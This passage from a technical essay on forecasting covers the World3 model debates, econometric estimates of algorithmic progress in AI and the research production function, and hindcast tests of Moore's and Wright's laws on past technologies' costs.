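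With progress of 5% a year, total use shrinks by 1% a year. All future use then adds up to 100 years' worth at today's rate, so 150 years' worth stays in the ground. The resource runs out only if progress is slower than 4.4% a year, so the assumed rate of progress determines whether a forecast includes a date when it runs out.

Doubling the resource and cutting its use to a quarter are large improvements, but they happen only once, so growth eventually overtakes them. Testing them therefore doesn't show what steady progress would do.

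The 1972 book had a table of similar calculations for 19 real resources. Known petroleum reserves would last 31 years at the current rate of use, 20 years if use kept growing, and 50 years if use kept growing but there turned out to be five times as much petroleum. Many readers took these figures as predictions, although defenders of the book say it never presented them that way. They would have failed as predictions, because the longest period ended in 2022 and petroleum had not run out. Costa-Alves and colleagues note that proved reserves grew over the decades because people discovered resources faster than they extracted them.

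### The critics and the replies

In 1972, Robert Boyd published a test of World2 in the journal *Science*. He added a stock of technology and changed the model's relationships to reflect the views of a technological optimist, and the collapse disappeared. The test showed that World2 could not settle the disagreement, because its results depended on which side's beliefs about technology went into it. It did not show that the optimists were right, since Boyd had built in their assumptions.

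The following year, researchers at the University of Sussex published *Models of Doom*, a detailed critique of both models. They concluded that the results were very sensitive to a few assumptions, which they considered too pessimistic. When they added continuing technical progress to the parts of the model that lacked it, they could postpone collapse indefinitely. Allen Kneese and a colleague at the research institute Resources for the Future similarly complained to the US Congress that the modellers let population, capital and pollution grow exponentially but allowed technology to improve only in separate steps.

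The *Limits to Growth* team replied that the Sussex researchers had applied small-scale reasoning to a global problem and offered no model of their own. It also complained that they had not specified the technical advances that would allow growth to continue. It is fair to ask this of anyone who predicts endless growth, but a critic can show that a conclusion depends on a missing assumption without having a better model.

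The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973). He complained that Forrester had not drawn any of the model's relationships from real data. He also compared its link between living standards and population growth with national statistics and concluded that Forrester had the relationship wrong. Bardi, who defends *The Limits to Growth*, notes that Nordhaus was targeting Forrester's book but that his criticisms extended to World3.

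Forrester, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had tested one relationship in isolation. In the full model, food, crowding and pollution change along with living standards, and all of them affect births and deaths. They added that they had used historical data to choose the model's numbers, although they had not estimated them statistically. In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), Branderhorst agrees with Forrester on both points.

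Their first point is sound, since nobody can infer the model's behaviour from a single curve. But if the modeller can adjust many curves and only their combined effect has to match history, many different sets of curves will match it, and they may lead to different futures.

Nordhaus returned to the subject after the team published an updated version of World3 in 1992. In Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, he reproduced the dispute with a model simple enough to solve on paper. Output depends on labour, capital, land and natural resources. The amount of land is fixed, and people use up a constant share of the remaining resources each year. With Nordhaus's figures for the importance of each input, the growth of output per person is

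g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1m) ÷ 0.8

where h is the rate of technical progress, n is population growth and m is the share of remaining resources used each year. The 0.2 is the combined share of land and resources in output, and the 0.1 is the share of resources alone.

If population grows by 1% a year and people use 0.5% of the remaining resources each year, output per person falls by 0.31% a year without technical progress, or 27% over a century. Technical progress of 0.25% a year is enough to stop the decline. Nordhaus puts the historical rate in developed countries at 1 to 2% a year. With 1% progress, output per person grows by about 0.94% a year and is two and a half times as high after a century.

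The World3 team claimed that feedback loops matter more than numbers. Within World3 itself, the claim held up fairly well. Branderhorst reports that small changes in some parameters can greatly alter a run, but that when Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, repeated such changes, the model still overshot and collapsed. The claim fails once the model includes steady technical progress. In Nordhaus's equation, raising one number, the rate of technical progress, from 0.2% to 0.3% turns permanent decline into permanent growth. Leaving technical progress out amounts to setting that rate to zero, which is a strong assumption.

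Nordhaus's result depends on an assumption as well. His equation lets producers replace a shrinking supply of resources with labour and capital, without any limit. He lists four situations in which growth would end if technology did not improve:

- producers cannot do without some minimum amount of a resource that is running out
- a growing population cannot do without some minimum amount of land to produce its food
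- population grows whenever incomes rise, until people are back at subsistence level
- pollution accumulates in proportion to output until it reaches a catastrophic level

The usual reply from economists, that rising prices will encourage people to find substitutes, doesn't rule out absolute scarcity. Nordhaus accepts that prices can signal such scarcity but not prevent it. He concludes that only evidence about substitution and technical progress can settle the question.

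*The Limits to Growth* tested optimistic technologies and growth still ended, as defenders of World3 point out. But most of those technologies in the 1972 runs were one-off improvements, which growth can overtake.

In the 1970s, a group at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina built a rival world model from very different assumptions. They thought the real limits were social and political, so they designed their model to test whether the world could meet everyone's basic needs, and concluded that it could. Like Boyd's test, this suggests that a world model's conclusions depend heavily on what its makers already believe about how the world works.

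Some people who knew World3 well had limited confidence in its numbers. Donella Meadows wrote in 1982 that she trusted its main qualitative conclusions but that some of its parameters were pure guesses. Hayes (2012), a science writer who had experimented with the model twenty years earlier, studied its equations and came away no more confident in its predictive power.

### Comparing World3 with later data

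In papers published in 2008, 2012 and 2014, Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios with what had happened since, and found that the world was following the standard run most closely.

Gaya Branderhorst repeated the exercise in her master's thesis at Harvard, which Turner supervised, and published it in a journal in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. She used the latest version of World3, which its makers had recalibrated in 1992 and extended in 2004 (Herrington, 2022, *The Limits to Growth model*). She compared four scenarios with data on ten variables: population, births, deaths, food, industrial output, services, pollution, non-renewable resources, human welfare and humanity's ecological footprint.

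She measured the fit in three ways. She compared the model's latest value with the data and accepted a gap of up to 20%. She compared how fast the two were changing and accepted a gap of up to 50%. Finally, she calculated the typical error over the whole period as a share of the average value, again with a limit of 20%:

error = √(average of (model − data)²) ÷ average of data

Branderhorst then counted how often each scenario came closest to the data. When scenarios tied, she counted all of them.

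| Scenario | Assumption | What happens later | Times closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, and people choose to limit growth | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

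She had expected the business-as-usual scenario to fit best, but it did not. She warned that the results were preliminary, because many of the scenarios' curves don't separate clearly until after 2020. The two scenarios that fit best lead to quite different futures, and she could not tell them apart with her data.

A good fit can mean little at this stage, as the resource example shows. Suppose one world has 250 years' worth of a resource at the initial rate of use, and another has 500. If use grows by 4% a year in both, their records of use will be identical for 60 years, until the first world suddenly runs out. Someone with only the first 50 years of data could fit either model perfectly. In World3, signs of depletion appear a little earlier, because extraction becomes more expensive as resources run down, but the problem is the same. Data that two scenarios predict equally well cannot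 make either more believable than the other.

A model with continuing technical progress could also match the trends from 1900 to 1970, which weakens an early defence of the Limits to Growth model. According to Creative Computing (1976), Dennis Meadows argued that the model's numbers were good because they matched those trends.

The thesis shows a much better fit for levels than for rates of change. In the business-as-usual scenario, the latest values were mostly within 20% of the data. But for six of the ten variables, including food, deaths and industrial output, none of the data series came within the 50% limit on rates of change. Forecasting a turning point means forecasting that the rate of change will reverse, so these misses are more informative than the close levels. Branderhorst cautions that rates of change are also the most sensitive part of her measure, and that one new year of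 data can shift them considerably.

Some versions predicted turning points for dates that have already passed. Nordhaus reports that in the main 1992 scenario, food production per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades. Branderhorst's food data, which run to 2013, were above all four of her scenarios. World2 was also wrong about population if, as eoinaldo says in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, it implied a collapse early in this century. The world's population passed 8 billion in 2022, a billion more than the peak in the 1974 report.

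The modellers can reasonably reply that they never claimed to predict dates. But if mistakes about timing don't count against the model, a good match over a few decades shouldn't count for much in its favour.

In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues changed the parameters of the 2004 version of World3 to match recent data more closely. The adjusted model still overshot and collapsed, with most peaks higher and a few years later. But they kept the model's equations, so they could not test whether something missing from those equations would prevent the collapse.

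Costa-Alves and colleagues took a similar approach in 2026 but paid more attention to where the model failed to match the data. They adjusted 54 of the model's constants to fit data from 1960 to 2020. Their version matched population and life expectancy to within about 5 or 6%, but its industrial output per person grew too slowly after the 2000s. They attribute this to the lack of any mechanism for rising productivity, much the same omission that economists complained about in the 1970s.

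They also could not estimate from the data how strongly pollution raises the death rate, because pollution in the model had not yet reached the level at which it begins to do so. The 1972 team had to guess the curve relating pollution to the death rate, and half a century of new data has not helped. A modeller could make the curve much steeper or flatter and hardly change the fit to the past, yet pollution causes the collapse in the scenario with twice the resources.

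### When a breakthrough would have to arrive

A model like World3 can't predict the invention of a new method, because nothing in it produces inventions. It can calculate when a steady trend will cross a threshold, but only if someone first assumes a rate of progress. The modeller can also add a sudden jump, as *The Limits to Growth* (1972) did for 1975, and see what follows. If the jump removes one limit and growth soon meets another, the simulation helps show how much that breakthrough would achieve by itself.

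It can also show how late a breakthrough can come and still keep a resource from running out. For the resource that would last 60 years, suppose a new process cuts its use per unit of output by 5% a year from the day it arrives. If the process arrives within about 20 years, the resource never runs out. By year 20, yearly use has grown to 2.2 times its original level, and all later use will add up to about 220 years' worth at the original rate, almost exactly what remains. If the process arrives in year 30 instead, the resource runs out around year 116.

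At the 20-year deadline, people have used only 12% of the resource, so they may see little sign of scarcity. A planner who waited for an obvious shortage before paying for research would probably be too late. A strength of simulations with growth and delays is that they can reveal this early deadline even if nobody knows when the process will be invented.

The chance that someone will invent a technology in time has to be estimated from other evidence. Even in his own 1973 energy model, which included a substitute for scarce fuels, Nordhaus took that technology and its cost as given. Some simulations of AI development try to calculate the rate of progress instead. To do that, a modeller needs to know how much progress a given amount of research will produce, which economists have tried to estimate from past data.

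## Econometric estimates of technical change

Economists can't observe technical progress directly, so they usually calculate it as a remainder. They measure how fast output has grown, subtract the growth that extra capital and labour can account for, and attribute the rest to technology. This is growth accounting, and its simplest form is

growth of technology = growth of output − s × growth of capital − (1 − s) × growth of labour

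where s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and s is 0.3. Capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points and labour for 0.7, which leaves 1.1% a year for technology.

According to an essay on the economics site VoxEU, the remainder accounts for most American growth in Robert Solow's version of this calculation, and the economist Moses Abramovitz called it "the measure of our ignorance". The remainder includes any source of growth that the statistician did not count. If better schooling added the equivalent of another 0.5% a year to the labour supply, counting it would lower the estimate for technology from 1.1% to 0.75%. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) lists several such measurement choices, including how to value education and how to estimate the income shares.

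Growth accounting also measures technical change only after it has happened. The calculation includes nothing about why technology improved, so projecting the 1.1% into the future means using a trend model.

### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

AI researchers estimate algorithmic progress in much the same way. They record how well models perform, subtract the improvement that larger training runs can explain, and credit the rest to better algorithms and data.

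Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted standard texts. They fitted an equation of the form

prediction error = a × N^(−p) × e^(−ut) + b × D^(−q) × e^(−vt)

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the amount of training text, and t is the year. The exponents p and q measure how much a larger model and more text help, and a and b set the overall level of error. The terms with u and v let the error shrink over time even if N and D stay the same. The equation uses the year to represent all changes in algorithms, without describing any of them.

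They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, or fell about threefold each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months. The equation falsely assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the developers with the best algorithms also train the largest models, some of the gain will be attributed to the wrong cause. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from the research group that produced several of these estimates, reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

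In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of compute more carefully. They combined 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability score and compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. Models in the same family share algorithms and data but differ in training compute, so differences in their scores show the effect of compute alone. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. After they subtracted this effect from the scores of leading models, an improvement of 0.297 points a year remained. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Estimates from the three families differed widely, and the full range was 1 to 50.

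The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, the analysis fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implied that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, while an average with weights chosen by judgement gave about 60-fold.

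These figures measure how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls after someone has reached it. Developers can catch up by training a small model on the output of a larger one, and the usual estimates of training compute leave out the compute used for the larger one. A forecast of when anyone will first reach a capability needs the rate of progress at the frontier, which may be quite different.

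### Gains that depend on scale

All three estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small transformers with individual innovations removed and measuring how much more compute each model needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than ten.

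Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network common in language modelling before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated that the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 3,360 since 2012, or 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this reduction came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale.

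| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly saving in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 2 to 6; later 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score from 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 (catch-up only) | Least compute used at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 around the analyst's own forecast of 20 |
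| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 times | Depends on scale and on the older algorithm used for comparison |

The two approaches give very different estimates of the transformer's contribution. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimates that it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, which is a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues put its share at 72%. They also show that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. For the same series of ever-larger modern models, progress is about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and zero relative to ordinary transformers.

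Forecasts of effective compute usually multiply the growth in training compute by the savings from better algorithms. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If developers stopped increasing training compute, this calculation would still give threefold growth. But if most of the measured savings came from running a few good algorithms at ever-larger scale, growth in effective compute could almost stop.

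The evidence for that pessimistic conclusion is thin. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that AI systems improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the likely reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer and is very small by today's standards, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor growing scale can easily explain the gain. The figure would be too high, however, if it includes gains from faster chips.

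However, a University of Chicago team writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances. If so, a compute shortage could delay the next major advance as well as reduce its benefits.

### The research production function

To forecast what more research would achieve, a modeller needs an equation that links research to progress. In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which firms pay for inventions because patents or secrecy let them profit from them. Models of this kind implied that growth should speed up as the number of researchers rises. But American growth had stayed roughly constant while the research workforce expanded. Charles Jones proposed a more flexible equation in 1995:

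growth of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, and its growth is the proportional increase per year.
- S is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- c is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- λ (lambda) measures how much faster technology grows when more people work on it at once. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles growth. If it is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, growth rises by only 41%.
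- β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that a given research effort produces. If β is negative, each advance makes the next one easier.

For technology to grow at a steady rate, S^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. This gives a simple way to estimate the ratio of the two exponents:

λ ÷ β = growth of A ÷ growth of S

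Economists define the returns to research as the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If technology improves by 5% a year while research effort grows by 10%, the ratio is about 0.5.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used this method in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort, had fallen in many fields. Keeping up the doubling of transistors on a computer chip, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that β is above zero in those fields. It also shows that a smooth trend such as Moore's law can depend on steadily growing research effort.

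The data limited their choice of fields. They wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but the price depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't construct a matching measure of research effort.

Estimates for software are even less certain. Erdil and colleagues put the returns to research at about 0.8 for computer chess and found higher values in some other areas. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a typical value of 1.25 from their work, combines it with an assumed λ of 0.4 to get a β of 0.32, and allows for about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in β. Whether these returns are above or below 1 matters in simulations where AI does the research.

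The ratio for AI is also uncertain because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If compute requirements fall tenfold a year instead of threefold, the growth rate of A, measured on a logarithmic scale, is about twice as high. The estimated returns then double too, even though the estimate of research effort hasn't changed.

Separating λ from β is harder still. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of λ from national and patent data that range from 0.10 to 0.85. The corresponding values of β range from nearly 1 to below zero, so the estimates conflict even on whether ideas become harder to find. For software, Erdil and colleagues report that researchers often can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the chosen measure of research effort has no effect on progress. The researchers may be using the wrong measure. For a chess program, it isn't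 obvious whether to count only its own developers or everyone who works on game-playing software.

### Breaks and changes in behaviour

*Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998), by the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, attributes large forecast errors mainly to structural breaks that shift averages or trends the model treats as fixed. A crude method that adapts quickly can therefore forecast more accurately than a carefully estimated equation, even if the equation fits past data better.

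The progress of the chess program Stockfish includes a break in trend. Its developers had made it steadily more efficient for years, and then its efficiency jumped in 2020 when they added a neural network. An equation estimated from the earlier improvements would not have predicted the jump.

Analysts can look for breaks in past data, but the results are often ambiguous. In 2024, Ho and colleagues found much faster algorithmic progress after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was usually small when they divided the data at other years. In 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the combined capability score of leading models began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are an obvious explanation, but the estimated break came several months before their release. On average, the method also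 reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none.

People may also change their behaviour because of the policy that the forecast is meant to inform. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to economic models in 1976. In his best-known example, past data showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might try to create jobs by allowing more inflation. But that relation held only because people had not expected the policy. Once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

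The Lucas critique applies to AI whenever someone uses past data to predict the effect of a new policy. Suppose a government limits the compute that developers may use for training. An analyst might assume that algorithmic efficiency will keep tripling every year. But progress might speed up, because developers who can't use more compute have a stronger reason to look for efficient algorithms, or slow down, if researchers need large training runs to find out which algorithms work. The analyst can't tell which effect would be larger using data from a period without a limit.

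Expectations alone can have similar effects. If companies come to believe that algorithms are decisive, they may hire more researchers and publish less, which would change both the rate of progress and the data available to measure it.

### Inputs that grow together

When two possible causes grow at steady rates, we can't tell statistically how much each contributed. Suppose technology and research effort have both doubled every year. A model with λ and β both equal to 1 fits this history perfectly, and so does a model with both equal to 0.1, however many years of data there are. In both models, the benefit of extra research (λ) exactly cancels the growing difficulty (β).

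Then AI automates much of the research. Research effort jumps tenfold overnight and goes on doubling every year after that.

| | λ and β are 1 | λ and β are 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress before automation | Doubles every year | Doubles every year |
| Growth rate immediately after automation | 10 times as high | 1.26 times as high |
| Total progress in the first year | 11-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Total progress in five years | 311-fold | 66-fold |

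Without automation, technology would have improved 32-fold in five years. A third model, with λ and β both zero, fits the past just as well and implies that automation makes no difference.

Real data on AI have the same weakness. Researchers scaled up models and improved algorithms at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate in the 2024 equation. The equation's two time trends, u and v, are also hard to separate. A higher value of one fitted the data almost as well as a higher value of the other, so Ho and colleagues could not show that either was different from zero. They could estimate only the combined effect with any confidence.

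To solve this problem, researchers need cases in which only one of the two inputs changed, rather than more data of the same kind. The comparison within Llama families and the experiments with small transformers are so useful because they provide such cases. Forecasters who use cost curves have similar difficulty separating learning from economies of scale.

### Short records

Data on modern language models are limited because their history is short and developers keep much of it secret. The 2025 estimate of six times a year depends on three Llama families with four models each. Two of the families give estimates of 4 or 5 times a year, and the third gives 20. Ho and colleagues repeated their 2024 analysis without transformers, which left about half the data. The central estimate hardly changed, but the interval for the halving time ran from −31 to 35 months. A negative halving time would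 mean that algorithms were getting worse, so the smaller dataset could not show whether they had improved.

Short records can also produce absurd trends. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Across the capability levels MIRI examined, the fitted savings ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that two inefficient models explained the high overall result. When the analyst removed both, the median saving stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The commenter withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable because the results varied so widely.

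Estimates of technical change can depend as much on the choice of performance level as on the choice of models. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. At 88% accuracy, the estimated halving time was 0.67 months.

AI companies could supply some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

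### Bounding a rate and testing an input

Even a wide range can be useful in a forecast. After reviewing the estimates, Epoch AI guesses that improvements in algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for a given capability about 10-fold each year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. Suppose some capability requires 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models. If training compute stays constant, developers will reach that level in about ten years at the low end of the range and in less than two years at the high end. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, they will take between 1.3 and 3.3 years. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore matters much less while spending on compute keeps growing.

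These dates mark when a steady trend would cross a threshold, assuming that past rates continue and that the required compute is known. The estimates can't be used to predict when someone will invent something comparable to the transformer. Researchers using these methods had difficulty measuring the transformer's effect even years after its invention.

Econometrics can also test whether an input belongs in a model. In the 2024 data, larger models and more training text clearly reduce prediction errors. But if a measure of research effort doesn't improve an equation's fit to past progress, a forecaster has little reason to trust its predictions about hiring ten times as many researchers. A failed test doesn't prove that research is useless, since steady growth in research effort can hide a real effect. Data from a period when research effort changed abruptly would provide a much better test.

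## Cost and performance curves tested on past technologies

The record of modern AI is too short to show how far ahead forecasters can safely extrapolate it. Older technologies have longer records, and researchers can use enough of these technologies to test one forecasting rule thousands of times. The largest tests use the cost of one unit, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity, because researchers can compare falling costs across very different products.

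### Two rules for falling costs

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers later found that the costs of many other products fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, though usually much more slowly. This regularity is generalised Moore's law:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(−μt)

Here μ is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. If μ is 0.1, cost falls by 9.5% a year and halves in about seven years.

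Theodore Wright proposed an older rule in 1936, after studying the cost of aeroplanes. In his version, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

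The two rules give different forecasts when production speeds up. If factories suddenly start making solar panels much faster, Wright's law implies that the price will fall faster too, while Moore's law implies that it will keep falling at the same rate.

### Testing six rules on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) made the first rigorous comparison of such rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They gathered every record they could find with at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, which gave them 62 technologies, mostly in chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The records covered 10 to 39 years.

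| Rule | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Generalised Moore's law | Time |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright's law | Cumulative production one year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production, to represent economies of scale |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

For each technology and rule, the researchers ran a hindcast from every possible year and measured the error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. On that scale, forecasting twice the actual cost is as large an error as forecasting half of it.

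Nordhaus's rule fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later data, so Nagy and colleagues removed it from the ranking. The rule's two inputs usually rise together, so their effects are hard to separate, as are those of compute and algorithms in AI. Wright's law gave the best forecasts overall, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse over short periods, and the rule by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse over long ones.

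Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest technologies to forecast.

The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 with each additional year ahead, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. If the square root starts at 0.15, for example, the error 20 years ahead is about 2.6 times the error ten years ahead.

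### Costs as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through all the past data and forecast from that line. Solar power had recently become more expensive than its trend, so their solar forecast begins with a sudden drop back to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest cost instead:

log cost next year = log cost this year − μ + shock

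This is a random walk with drift. The drift, μ, is the average yearly improvement, and the shock is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Shocks last, so if a shortage raises the price by 20% this year, the forecast starts from the higher price. On average, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the trend line, especially over short periods.

The main advantage is that the model also predicts how wrong its forecasts will be. There are two sources of error. First, each future year brings a new shock with variance K². Over τ years these add up to τK². Second, the forecaster has to estimate the drift by averaging m past yearly changes, and that average has a variance of K²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes τ²K²/m. Adding the two gives

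variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The second source becomes the larger one when the forecast looks further ahead than the past data reach back.

Suppose the logarithm of a product's cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, with yearly noise that has a standard deviation of 0.15, and we have 20 past yearly changes. The median forecast for ten years ahead is e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The error variance is 0.15² × (10 + 10²/20), or 0.34, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of outcomes lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, which is a range from e^(−1 − 1.14) to e^(−1 + 1.14), or about 12% to 115% of today's cost. The product could plausibly be more expensive in ten years than it is today, even after 20 years of fairly steady progress.

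| What the range allows for | 95% range in ten years, as a share of today's cost |
|---|---|
| Future shocks only, with the drift known exactly | 15% to 93% |
| Also an error in the estimated drift | 12% to 115% |
| Also an error in the estimated noise | 11% to 124% |
| Future shocks, an error in the drift, and shocks that partly carry over into the next year | 8% to 169% |

The last row uses a refinement that Farmer and Lafond added after testing the simple model.

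### What the hindcasts showed

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. They based each one on only five yearly changes in cost, which let them make many forecasts from short records.

The errors grew with time in roughly the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The likely reason is that shocks are not independent. A year of unusually slow progress tends to precede another one. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over:

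change in log cost = −μ + this year's shock + θ × last year's shock

With θ at 0.63, the model matched the errors well at almost every distance. Some of this carry-over may come from averaging prices over a year, which can create a similar pattern.

They then divided each error by the size the refined formula predicts for it. If the model is right, this puts the error in a one-year forecast for milk and the error in a 15-year forecast for transistors on the same scale, and all the errors together should follow Student's t distribution. This distribution resembles a bell curve but allows more extreme values, because the forecaster has to estimate the noise from a few years of data. With θ at 0.63, the errors followed it closely, and the remaining differences were no larger than chance would produce. The model without any carry-over failed the test badly.

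This result lets a forecaster use data on many technologies to judge how uncertain a forecast for one of them is. Solar modules had only 33 yearly cost changes by 2013, too few to check any method's long-range forecasts. Farmer and Lafond used the pooled test to estimate a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies were improving, including the years their hindcasts were meant to predict. One of the 13 technologies they dropped was nuclear electricity, and someone in 1960 couldn't have known that it would become more expensive. They also chose θ to match the errors. When they estimated it separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25, and the model with that value failed the test. The errors were therefore larger than the measured carry-over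 can explain, possibly because the trends themselves sometimes changed.

Chemicals and basic materials account for 39 of the 53 technologies, so the sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Many of their records come from a book published in 1972 and therefore stop before the oil shocks of the 1970s, which could have caused errors in many of the forecasts at once. American milk's 79-year record supplies about a fifth of all the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that the overall pattern held when they gave each technology equal weight or removed a random half of them.

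Forecast errors fell steadily as the number of past changes used in the forecasts rose from 4 to 16, so older data helped. If trends often changed abruptly, recent data alone should have done better. Beyond about 11 years, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although there is little data at that range.

Technologies that improved faster also had noisier progress. A typical technology improving by 10% a year had yearly noise of about 0.10, and one improving by 50% a year had about 0.40. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) offers a possible explanation. Like Arthur, it treats each new design as a combination of earlier ideas. In its model, how fast a technology improves depends partly, and perhaps largely, on how its components interact, rather than on the money or talent devoted to it. Noise in the model is proportional to the rate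 of progress.

### Why production figures add so little

If manufacturers learn by doing, production figures should improve a forecast considerably. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this on 51 of the same technologies, with a version of Wright's law that also works from yearly changes:

change in log cost = −w × change in log cumulative production + shock

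Even using the actual production figures for the years being forecast, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

Cumulative production tends to grow at a steady rate. If it grows by r a year in logarithms, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = w × r, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. For solar modules, w is 0.38 and r is 0.318, which gives a yearly fall in log price of 0.121, the same as the fall measured directly from prices.

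Cumulative production grows more steadily than annual production because one unusual year adds little to a large total. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this effect. If annual production grows by 10% a year and its growth rate typically varies by 20 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 4.5 points. Wright's law would have a clearer advantage if production were more erratic, because forecasters could estimate w more precisely.

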